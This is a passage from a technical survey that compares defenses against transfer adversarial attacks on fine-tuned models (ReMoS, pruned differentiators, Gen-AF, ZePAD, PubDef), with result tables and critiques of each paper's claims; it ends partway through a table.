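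On the image tasks, ReMoS reduced clean accuracy by less than 2%. Attack success fell to about a quarter of its level under ordinary fine-tuning (25% on ResNet18 and 22% on ResNet50), often as low as with training from scratch. Counting added several minutes, and choosing the weights added up to about three more. The training itself took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, reaching its best accuracy within 50 minutes on indoor scenes and 100 minutes on birds.

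*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) repeated the comparison and found that ReMoS removed only 10% of the weights in ResNet18 and 3% in ResNet50. The paper's own method, SeaM, removes more. In one set of tests on ResNet18, the attack success rate was 44% with fine-tuning, 20% with ReMoS and 12% with SeaM.

Surprisingly, resetting 3% of a network's weights blocks most attacks. The size of the weights clearly matters, because pruning the smallest 80% left attack success on images slightly higher than before. It is less clear that the relevance counts matter, because none of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with ReMoS resets the same number of large weights chosen at random. All their attacks on images were also built on the base model, so general robustness remains untested.

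### Checking each answer with pruned models

In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) leave the fine-tuned model as it is and add a set of checkers. They call these distilled differentiators, though "distilled" here means pruned. Each differentiator distinguishes only two classes. To make one, the owner removes the filters and connections in the base that those two classes activate least, then trains what remains on images of the two classes. The owner then prunes and retrains the unfrozen layers several more times to recover accuracy.

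A task with K classes has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3,403 for the 83 people in the face-recognition task. Running every differentiator would be far too slow, so the fine-tuned model classifies the image first. If it predicts person 12, the system picks five differentiators at random from the 82 that compare person 12 with someone else. It rejects the image if any of the five gives a different answer.

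| | Faces, undefended | Faces, defended | Traffic signs, undefended | Traffic signs, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.1% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| Targeted attack success | 92.5% | 6.1% | 43.5% | 5.6% |
| Untargeted attack success | 99.8% | 8.5% | 95.2% | 8.1% |

This defense stops most untargeted attacks, unlike neuron-distance training. When Wu and colleagues ran that training on the same tasks, the attacks still succeeded 79.0% of the time on faces and 62.7% on signs. But the researchers count a rejected image as a failed attack, even though rejection would suit an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition.

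On one processor core, checking an image raised the time per answer from 0.54 to 2.11 seconds. Wu and colleagues report a setup time of 36 minutes, compared with 25 for neuron-distance training, and 3% more memory. The setup time and memory figures seem too low for the full set of 3,403 differentiators. Thirty-six minutes would allow about 0.6 seconds to train each one, and the extra memory covers roughly one pruning mark per weight of a single network, though each differentiator is pruned differently.

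### Attackers who repeat the defense

Wu and colleagues tested attackers who know about the differentiators. In one test, the attacker could build pruned models in the same way but didn't know what fraction of each layer the owner had removed. Untargeted attacks on faces succeeded 40.0% of the time, up from 8.5%, and targeted attacks 10.1%, up from 6.1%. When the attacker had exact copies of the pruned models, the rates rose to 80.1% and 26.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system remains robust when attackers know the strategy, which is hard to reconcile with an 80.1% success rate. The pruning fractions are also a weak secret, since more than half of the differentiators can share the same ones.

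Zhang and colleagues did not test such an attacker against ReMoS or Renofeation. ReMoS looks more exposed than Renofeation because it has no random component before fine-tuning. An attacker with similar images would get similar counts, reset many of the same weights and start from nearly the same network as the owner. The resulting surrogate would probably be closer to the private model than the base model is.

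An attacker who repeats Renofeation would start from different random weights. In the toy example, their copy would share the first two weights with the private model but not the last two, so it would be no better than the base as a surrogate. The attacker could still train several copies and look for inputs that fool all of them. Such inputs would tend to exploit the weaknesses that come with the features. It is an open question whether enough of these weaknesses remain in a real network for this to work.

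The closest evidence comes from the speech models of Nafez and colleagues, who trained six of them only on attacks built on the base. Against all six, attacks built on a surrogate trained with the same defense caused word error rates of at least 48.6%, compared with at most 32.7% for attacks built on the base. These private models and their surrogates started from the same public weights, so the result is more worrying for ReMoS than for Renofeation.

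An attacker who can query the private model may not need to know what defense it uses. In *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), the attacker trains a local student on the private model's answers, builds adversarial examples on the student, and tries them on the private model. The attacker then adds the failed examples to the student's training data and repeats the process. Random starting weights don't prevent this attack, because the student learns from the finished private model, not from the base.

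### Larger models

No published work seems to test Renofeation on a foundation model, a very large base that serves many tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe it as limited to convolutional networks, an older type of image model. They left it out of their text experiments because it could not reach reasonable accuracy on text. They did test ReMoS on two language models, BERT (110 million weights) and RoBERTa. The attacks replaced words in the input, and the attacker knew the private dataset. The two tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

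| Model and task | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | Clean accuracy, ReMoS | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, small weights pruned | Attack success, ReMoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | 92.20% | 92.03% | 85.30% | 67.70% | 62.23% |
| BERT, questions | 89.42% | 88.45% | 74.94% | 62.11% | 45.16% |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 94.40% | 92.08% | 84.94% | 58.48% | 49.46% |
| RoBERTa, questions | 90.25% | 89.60% | 74.02% | 56.61% | 36.36% |

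ReMoS was much less effective here than on images. Simply pruning the smallest weights, which had not helped on images, accounted for more than half of the average improvement.

Starting from random weights is also least practical for the largest models. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, several expensive graphics cards and considerable skill, and most owners use a public base because they lack these.

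Discarding the weights might not be enough either. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that attacks on systems built on open vision models transferred substantially between different architectures, as they did with the deepfake detectors. For two systems that outline objects in images, attacks made with a mismatched surrogate did more damage than those made with a matched one.

It is also unclear how often large models need such a drastic defense. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), attacks made on the public model transferred poorly after full fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with LoRA gave no protection. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks on speech models still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of recordings. Differences between the attacks may partly explain these results, since resizing or flipping an image is enough to disrupt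 the task-agnostic one.

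## Adversarial fine-tuning of public image encoders

Random starts and pruning are meant to remove what a private model shares with its base. Adversarial training instead teaches the model to answer correctly on attacked inputs, so in principle it works no matter which model the attacker used to build those inputs. Gen-AF and ZePAD apply it to public image encoders. In their published tests, both defenses stop most attacks built on the public encoder, but the tests don't include an attacker who has the tuned weights.

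### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the image, and ε for the largest change allowed to any pixel. The inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ that raises the loss most. It usually takes several small steps along the sign of the input gradient and clips δ to stay within ε, a procedure called projected gradient descent. The outer update then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. Every batch needs a new search, because changing the weights changes which δ raises the loss most. With seven search steps, one update takes about eight forward and backward passes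 through the network instead of one.

Suppose an attacker uses the public base to make a perturbation u no larger than ε. The inner search could have chosen u too, so

L(f_θ(x + u), y) ≤ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

If training makes the right-hand side small, an attack from the base or any other model can't do much damage. In the toy classifier with four weights, on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), each unit of weight on the first two coordinates adds 1 − e to the worst possible score, while each unit on the last two subtracts e. Training therefore pushes the last two weights to zero, as in the robust model.

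The inequality covers only perturbations of the size and kind used in training, so it doesn't cover a visible patch. It also depends on the model generalizing to new images and on the inner search finding a perturbation close to the true worst case. Training on a fixed set of attacks, which the next section covers, omits the repeated search, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### Why an ordinary base is a poor place to start

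Almost all widely used public models had no adversarial training themselves. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adversarially fine-tuned six such models on five tasks. They compared a fixed ε with one that grows during training. These are their results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, with robust accuracy measured under a multi-step white-box attack with ε = 4/255:

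| Task | Clean, fixed ε | Robust, fixed ε | Clean, growing ε | Robust, growing ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 7.70% | 4.80% | 73.80% | 32.00% |
| Car models | 60.20% | 29.70% | 84.70% | 43.20% |
| Bird species | 72.25% | 41.87% | 82.29% | 41.61% |
| Dog breeds | 61.89% | 26.89% | 72.70% | 24.32% |
| Everyday objects | 79.97% | 57.16% | 85.43% | 56.39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning starts to learn a task in the first epoch, but Ngnawé and colleagues found that it also raises the loss on attacked images. Learning the task and resisting attacks evidently require different changes to the base's weights. When training used attacked images from the start, accuracy didn't begin to rise until about epoch 10 of 50 for everyday objects, epoch 25 for cars and after epoch 30 for aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, and with a fixed ε (the limit on how much an attack can change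 an image), the aircraft model learned almost nothing.

Their remedy is to train on clean images for 12 epochs, raise ε steadily until epoch 37, and then hold it at its full value. This increased clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task, both at the original final ε and at double that value. But it did not make up for the base model's lack of robustness. On the aircraft task, a Swin-Base model with adversarial pretraining reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy with a fixed ε. The ordinary Swin-Base with the growing ε matched that clean accuracy but reached only 32.0% robust accuracy.

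Another way to protect clean accuracy is to limit how far the encoder's features can move. Khodabandeh and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, do this without labels. Their objective is

minimize the average of [ max d(φ(x + δ), φ₀(x)) ] subject to d(φ(x), φ₀(x)) ≤ ρ · m(x)

where φ₀ is the public encoder, φ the tuned one, d the distance between features, and ρ · m(x) the movement allowed for each clean image. Training pulls the features of an attacked image toward the public encoder's features for the clean image. Khodabandeh and colleagues report minimal loss of clean accuracy. Like the speech models of Nafez and colleagues, their encoder stays close to its base on clean inputs while becoming harder to attack.

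### Training only some of the weights

Adversarially training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so some owners use LoRA here too, though it tends to produce less robust models than full adversarial fine-tuning. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, suspected that LoRA's small added matrices can't make the changes needed for robustness. They adversarially trained a vision transformer, ViT-B, and added up the size of each weight's gradients throughout training. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. Their method picks out the top 5% with one epoch of adversarial training, then trains only those weights.

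On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this method gave 3.04 points more clean accuracy than LoRA and 2.83 points more robust accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack. It also beat full adversarial fine-tuning under all four attacks tested, but fell slightly short of it on two other transformers. The method saves memory but not computation, since each step still calculates the gradient for every weight.

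The resulting model shares over 95% of its weights with the public base. A white-box attack is normally stronger than one prepared on the base, so this model's protection can't depend on differing from its base. Unlike neuron-distance training, adversarial training doesn't require owners to maximize the model's distance from the base.

It is less clear that the selected weights are specifically responsible for robustness. When Wang, Ding and Wang set the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained model, robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%. A model that misclassifies most clean images will also have low robust accuracy, so the drop in robust accuracy may reflect general damage to the model.

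In ordinary fine-tuning, robustness also depends on which weights are trained. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that adjusting inner layers such as attention balanced robustness and accuracy better than training every weight or only the last layer. During training, robustness first rose along with accuracy, then peaked and declined.

### How Gen-AF works

In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to protect classifiers built on public encoders trained on unlabeled images. They first tested existing defenses on a traffic-sign task. When they adversarially trained only the last layers, attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average, because the attacker had an exact copy of the frozen encoder. The average success rate was also above 50% when they distilled the encoder into a new one.

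Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first trains the whole model on attacked images with the loss

CrossEntropy(f(x + δ), y) + 20 · L_gr

The second term, L_gr, keeps an attack from rearranging the images in feature space. For every pair of images in a batch, Zhou and colleagues compute a relative distance between the two images' features, once for the clean versions (W) and once for the attacked versions (V). Then

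L_gr = Σ [ W log(W / V) + (1 − W) log((1 − W) / (1 − V)) ]

where the sum runs over the pairs. The term is zero if the attack leaves every relative distance unchanged. If it shrinks one from 0.5 to 0.2, that pair adds about 0.22.

The encoder's learning rate is 0.0001, and the new classifier's is fifty times higher. This difference was essential. On STL10, a ten-class task with 5,000 labeled training images, the first stage reached 77.84% clean accuracy with these rates. Raising the encoder's rate to 0.001 cut accuracy to 56.09%, and raising it to 0.01 cut accuracy to 24.51%.

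The second stage is meant to regain clean accuracy without losing robustness. Zhou and colleagues take each layer in turn and look for the small change in its weights that most increases the loss on attacked images. They then use clean images to train the 20% of layers with the smallest increases, and freeze the rest.

The published algorithm for Gen-AF generates the attacked images only once, before the first stage, by running projected gradient descent on the starting model. The attacks therefore target the public encoder with a new classifier on top, not the model as it changes during training. If the code does the same, Gen-AF trains on fixed attacks, and the inequality above doesn't apply to it. The running times are consistent with this, since an epoch took 20.9 seconds on average for Gen-AF and 60.9 for TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training that repeats the search for attacks.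 However, Gen-AF's clean second stage would also lower its average.

### What Gen-AF costs

Zhou and colleagues ran 600 tests, combining ten ways of pretraining an encoder, two pretraining datasets, six tasks and five attacks. Each attack makes a universal perturbation, with no pixel changing by more than 10/255. The strongest when the attacker lacked the pretraining data was AdvEncoder, which trains a generator to alter an image's fine detail. Averaging their figures over the ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 gives:

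| Task | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, Gen-AF | AdvEncoder attack, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 85.5% | 74.0% |
| STL10 | 82.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Animals | 80.0% | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet20 (20 ImageNet classes) | 57.3% | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| House numbers | 93.0% | 86.4% | 76.6% |

Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy on three tasks and raised it on the other three. The gain on ImageNet20 was 24 points, which adversarial training rarely produces, so the ordinary model for that task was probably poorly trained. A fair baseline would be trained in the same two stages, with the same learning rates, but only on clean images. Without that baseline, it is unknown how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, even on the tasks where accuracy rose.

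The averages also hide a lot of variation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AdvEncoder was 87.55% for one encoder and 34.71% for another.

On STL10, Gen-AF reached a clean accuracy of 68.69%, compared with 50.79% for TRADES and 22.19% for training with projected gradient descent, both standard adversarial training methods. The gap may be largely due to learning rates, since clean accuracy stayed below 40% when Zhou and colleagues trained Gen-AF's first stage with a single optimizer for the encoder and classifier. The standard methods might do much better with a lower learning rate for the encoder, or if ε increased during training, as in the work of Ngnawé and colleagues.

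Gen-AF also helped against a backdoored encoder. The backdoor's success rate fell from 98.64% to 3.24% on traffic signs, but only from 99.14% to 30.74% on house numbers.

### ZePAD's three encoders

In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang argue that Gen-AF loses too much clean accuracy. In one setting they cite, it raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

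That example mixes up two encoders. In the original paper, 68.69% and 62.28% are the STL10 results for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR. That encoder's clean accuracy was 62.81% with ordinary training, and Gen-AF raised it to 68.69%. The 81.99% is for a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy Gen-AF raised to 82.14%. For undefended models, the main tables by Zhou and colleagues give attack success rather than robust accuracy, so the 35.58% probably comes from somewhere else. Gen-AF does lower average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but not in this example.

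ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own classification head. Two are public encoders with different pretraining methods, which the owner tunes on attacked images with nearly the same loss as Gen-AF's first stage. The owner trains the third locally, on clean images only. Lei, Yang and Zhang expect an attack on one public encoder to work less well on the others, and they expect the local encoder to keep clean accuracy high. As in Gen-AF, the published algorithm makes the attacked images before tuning begins, using a "noise generator" that the paper doesn't identify. AdvEncoder, the main test attack, also uses a generator. If the two generators are the same, the owner tuned the public encoders on the same attack later used to test them.

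To combine the answers, ZePAD takes each encoder's highest class probability, m, and computes

c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

Each encoder's share of the vote is its c divided by the sum of all three c values. If the encoders' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their shares are about 70%, 19% and 12%. The exponential gives a confident encoder much more influence than simple averaging would.

Averaged over eleven encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

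| Task | Clean, baseline | Clean, ZePAD | AdvEncoder attack, baseline | AdvEncoder attack, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| Animals | 88.52% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 88.46% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 74.93% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09% | 73.41% | 33.15% | 62.48% |
| House numbers | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

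The owner needs to tune the public encoders only once and can then train new heads for other tasks, but the resulting models can be less accurate. Encoders tuned on CIFAR-10 gave 77.12% clean accuracy on house numbers and 59.47% under attack, compared with 94.59% and 86.97% for encoders tuned on house numbers. Running three encoders increased the time to process 256 images from 0.054 to 0.071 seconds and memory use from 67 to 157 megabytes.

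### What "zero-sacrifice" compares

The ZePAD paper never defines its baseline. It is probably a public encoder with frozen weights and a trained head, because it does well on CIFAR-10, where the encoder learned its features, and badly on traffic signs and house numbers. An owner who can train a whole new encoder on the private data can do better on those two tasks. With ordinary training, the models of Zhou and colleagues averaged 93.0% on house numbers and 94.9% on traffic signs. Compared with those figures, ZePAD's gain on house numbers drops from 28 points to less than 2, and its 15-point gain on traffic signs disappears. Its gain on animals remains, because its baseline on animals was already higher than the figure Zhou and colleagues reported.

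ZePAD's clean accuracy also depends little on the public encoders. When the encoder under attack was pretrained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, baseline accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.34% to 69.72%, but ZePAD's fell only from 93.57% to 93.18%. Most of its clean accuracy evidently comes from training on the private images.

An ablation by Lei, Yang and Zhang, who removed one part of the system at a time, supports this. They used the animal photographs and one public encoder, DINO. The complete system's scores match those for encoders tuned on CIFAR-10, not on the animal photographs.

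| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.01% | 35.46% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial tuning | 90.84% | 59.40% |
| No second public encoder | 91.57% | 70.35% |
| No local encoder | 84.51% | 72.47% |
| Complete ZePAD | 91.66% | 74.71% |

The gain on clean images disappears without the local encoder. The test doesn't include the local encoder on its own, which might have done nearly as well on clean images as the whole system. It also doesn't include a group of three encoders all fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the private data, which would be the right baseline for a claim of zero sacrifice.

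Over half of the improvement under attack comes from using more encoders. Adding two encoders without adversarial tuning raised accuracy from 35.46% to 59.40%, and tuning raised it another 15 points. Ordinary encoders have little robustness, so the first 24 points probably arose because the attacker prepared the attack on only one of the three. This decoupling should weaken if the attacker prepares for all three.

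In another set of tests, the baseline seems to combine two public encoders, since it often scores higher than either did alone. ZePAD's average clean accuracy was slightly lower than this baseline's on three of the six tasks, by 1.94 points on CIFAR-10, 0.64 on STL10 and 0.48 on ImageNet20.

Other tests used CLIP, a much larger public encoder trained on images and text, as the adversarially tuned part. Clean accuracy on STL10 was 96.82%, compared with 82.40% for the baseline. But the baseline still used the small encoders, so much of the gain may come from CLIP itself.

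### What the attackers knew

| Tests | The attacker had | The attacker lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-AF, main tests | The public encoder and, for half the encoders, its pretraining data | The tuned weights and the private data |
| Gen-AF, transfer tests | A different public encoder | The target's public encoder, its tuned weights and the private data |
| ZePAD, main tests | One of its two public encoders and the pretraining data | The other public encoder, the local encoder and all tuned weights |
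| ZePAD, "white-box" tests | Both public encoders and their pretraining data | The local encoder and all tuned weights |
| Ngnawé and colleagues; Wang, Ding and Wang | The tuned weights | Nothing needed for the attack |

None of the attacks used to test Gen-AF and ZePAD were adapted to the defense. Even ZePAD's "white-box" attacker has access only to the two base encoders. Under that attack, ZePAD's accuracy was 80.05% on CIFAR-10 and 89.10% on house numbers, but 52.35% on ImageNet20, about 10 points lower than in the main tests. Attack size mattered more. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across five of the encoders fell from 79.46% to 57.75% when the attacker could change pixels by 16/255 instead of 10/255.

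These figures can't be compared with the white-box results of Ngnawé and colleagues, who searched for a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is weaker because it has to work on most images at once. The attacker's knowledge can also matter a great deal. Nafez and colleagues trained speech models on attacks built on the base model, and those models did far worse under a white-box attack.

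No one seems to have published a test that attacks all of ZePAD's encoders and its voting rule together. Because the rule is a smooth formula, someone with the weights could calculate the gradient of the combined answer and use it to run the usual search for adversarial images. A defense-aware attacker could instead adversarially tune copies of the two public encoders, train a local encoder on similar pictures, and attack that combination. The tuned copies might even be better surrogates than the public originals, as discussed later under defense-aware attackers.

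ZePAD's voting rule could make such an attack easier. Suppose the attacker makes the local encoder 99% sure of a wrong label in a ten-class task, while the two tuned encoders each give the right label 60% probability and spread the rest evenly. Plain averaging gives the right label 40% and the wrong one 36%, so the system answers correctly. ZePAD's rule gives the local encoder 73% of the vote, so the wrong label wins by 73% to 16%.

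Lei, Yang and Zhang expect the local encoder to be less confident on attacked images, because it never saw any in training. Their proof assumes that each encoder's probabilities are accurate for data like its own training data, which may not hold for images designed to fool it. They measured confidence under attacks built on the public encoders, not on the local one. Even in these easier tests, the rule adds little protection. On CIFAR-10 with five encoders, it gave 77.74% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.84% for plain averaging, and clean accuracy was almost the same. An owner worried about attackers who know the defense might be better off with plain averaging.

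## Training against attacks precomputed on public models

Adversarial training is slow because every change to the weights requires a new search for attacks. An owner who expects attacks only from public models can skip most of that work, because those models don't change. The owner can build attacks on them once, store the altered images and train on them like any other data. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) did this for image classifiers. Its models resisted transfer attacks much better than adversarially trained ones and lost little clean accuracy, but they have no protection against a white-box attacker.

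### The attacker PubDef is meant to stop

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights of every public model trained for the same task and can build attacks on any of them. The attacker can send one or more altered inputs to the target, but can't train or fine-tune a model or refine an attack through repeated queries.

Sitawarin and colleagues exclude stronger attackers because an owner has other ways to stop them. Keeping the weights secret prevents white-box attacks, and limiting or monitoring queries hinders attackers who need thousands of them. Neither measure stops someone who sends a single image prepared elsewhere. But they also assume that attackers can't train a model, which is a strong assumption. In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, a summary of the work, they acknowledge that their threat model is weaker than the usual one for transfer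 attacks.

### A game between attacks and models

Each attack pairs a source model S with an algorithm A that uses S to build the altered image. In the simplest version of the game, the owner trains a separate model against each pair and picks one of these models at random for each input. The owner's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images, and the attacker's is the negative of that.

Suppose there are two attacks and two models, and each model is 90% accurate against its own attack and 50% accurate against the other. An owner who always uses the same model gets 50%, because the attacker will choose the other attack. Choosing a model by coin toss for each image gives 70%, whichever attack the attacker chooses. Sitawarin and colleagues found that with the best strategies for four source models and one algorithm, projected gradient descent, the owner's expected accuracy was 73.0%.

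The owner can do better by training one model on all the attacks:

minimize the average of [ L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

Here xᵢ is the image x altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight on that attack. With equal weights, a single model was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate against each of the four attacks. There is no known efficient way to find the best strategies in this version of the game, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee an optimal result.

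Sitawarin and colleagues tried six ways of weighting the attacks, including drawing one at random for each training step and giving more weight to those with a higher loss. The choice mattered little on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, accuracy under the worst attack ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%. The main ImageNet result is the highest of the six, so it probably slightly overstates the defense's accuracy.

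### What a fixed attack fails to teach

The toy classifier with four weights shows how this differs from adversarial training. The base's weights are (2, 2, 1, 1), so its attack lowers every coordinate of the input by e. Through the last two weights of a new model, this attack changes the score by −e(w₃ + w₄). Training on the stored attack therefore rewards making those weights negative, which leads toward the decoupled model, (2, 1, −1, −2). That model is still vulnerable to an attack computed from its own weights. Adversarial training would reverse the attack on a coordinate as soon as the corresponding weight changed sign, so the model would gain nothing by flipping the sign.

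Adding a different source removes some of these easy solutions. If a second public model has weights (2, 2, −1, −1), its attack raises the last two coordinates, and a model that does well against both attacks needs w₃ + w₄ near zero. The weights (1.5, 1.5, 1, −1) satisfy this and score 3 − 3e under either stored attack, but only 3 − 5e under an attack on the model's own weights.

### Choosing three or four source models

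The variety of the sources mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel (ℓ∞), adversarial training with a limit on the total size of the change (ℓ2), and training to tolerate corruptions such as noise and blur. They start with any ordinary model and the most robust model from each of the other three groups. After training, they test the defended model against attacks from every public model. If another model in a group produces much stronger attacks than the chosen one, they use it instead. For CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, they found no suitable public ℓ2 models, so they used three sources.

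Leaving out a group on CIFAR-10 had these effects:

| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| No ℓ∞ model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| No ℓ2 model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| No corruption-robust model | 94.9% | 56.9% |

Using 8, 12 or all 24 sources raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. *CARE* (2024), which tests defenses for security applications, also found that varied sources help. Models resisted 80% of transfer attacks when trained on attacks from a single simple network and more than 95% when trained on attacks from an ensemble.

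### Results against 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks on 24 public models, half with ordinary training and half robust, using 11 algorithms. They report each defense's accuracy against the most damaging of the 264 model-algorithm combinations. The adversarially trained baseline is the best public model with PubDef's architecture. DVERGE and TRS, the ensemble methods that diversify features or gradients, were also adversarially trained.

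| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not tested | not tested |
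| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

DVERGE's CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about the method, because its developers designed it for CIFAR-10 and it is hard to train on other datasets. Training a DVERGE or TRS ensemble on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. On CIFAR-10, about half of their protection came from the added adversarial training. Without it, accuracy under attack was 33.4% for DVERGE and 30.1% for TRS.

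Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a defense that makes a private model's gradients differ from those of public models. They applied the TRS penalties to a group made up of the public source models, which they kept fixed, and one private model in training. This "Frozen TRS" reached 86.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% under attack, both well below PubDef's results. Training on the attacks themselves evidently works better than penalizing similar gradients.

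PubDef's lead over adversarial training is less certain on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The attack sources listed for those first two datasets appear to include the baseline models themselves. If so, only the baselines faced white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 list doesn't include the baseline, so the 20-point gap there is a fairer measure of PubDef's lead.

Requiring the same architecture also leaves out the strongest adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under a strong white-box attack. A RobustBench model for CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under attack. PubDef's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only a point higher, and its accuracy under white-box attack is zero. But both RobustBench models are larger networks trained with synthetic images, 300 million for CIFAR-10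 and 50 million for CIFAR-100, which most owners of private models couldn't match.

### Attacks that PubDef had not seen

PubDef trains on only three or four of the 264 attacks, all made with projected gradient descent. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. The corresponding drops were from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet. The worst attack on ImageNet combined momentum with several ways of transforming the image, and its source model was a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target.

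On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues swapped one source after testing against all the public models, so the unseen attacks were not entirely new to the defender. They made no swap on CIFAR-10.

PubDef's developers suspect that it generalizes well because transfer attacks occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes to an image. Within each of the two groups of adversarially trained models, the attacks' changes to the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24. For three sample images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in these groups. But the similarity among attacks from ordinary models was only 0.04, so this explanation doesn't account for PubDef's resistance to attacks from ordinary models it never trained against.

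*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports much poorer generalization between attack methods. Training on projected gradient descent attacks cut their success to 0.3% or less on all five detectors, but the simpler one-step method still succeeded up to 42.7% of the time. An owner therefore can't assume that resistance to one algorithm will carry over to others. PubDef's tests also cover only faint changes with a per-pixel limit, not visible patches.

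The reported worst case also assumes that the attacker uses the same source and algorithm for every image. An attacker who can send several versions of an image could do better. If two attacks each fool the model on 11% of images, with no overlap, trying both succeeds on 22%. The gain could be large, as it was when Mamede and colleagues chose the best source for each image against deepfake detectors. Sitawarin and colleagues tested attacks built on several public models at once, but these did less damage than the best single source (the model kept 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6%). They left more sophisticated combinations to future work.

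### Training cost

Let T be the time for one epoch of adversarial training. Building the stored attacks takes about 16T for four source models, four altered versions of each image and ten search steps per version. Each training epoch then takes about 0.2T, because it involves no search. Over 50 epochs, the total is 16T + 10T = 26T, compared with 50T for adversarial training. Over the 200 epochs that Sitawarin and colleagues used for the CIFAR models, the total would be 56T, compared with 200T.

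An owner can reuse the stored attacks when training more models or trying other settings. Storing one version of each image instead of four would cut the initial 16T to 4T. Doing so lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. The 0.2T figure applies to training that draws one attack per step. The best ImageNet result came from training on all the stored attacks at every step, which takes longer.

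### White-box attacks and repeated queries

A white-box attack with enough search steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Small changes to the input in some directions still cause errors, and training has only made those directions different from the ones an attacker can find using public models.

An attacker can also find them without the weights, by querying the model. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the Square attack, which changes random square patches of the image and uses the model's confidence scores to decide which changes to keep. They then added random noise to the inputs, an existing defense against query attacks. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where the noise level is its standard deviation:

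| Model | Noise | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
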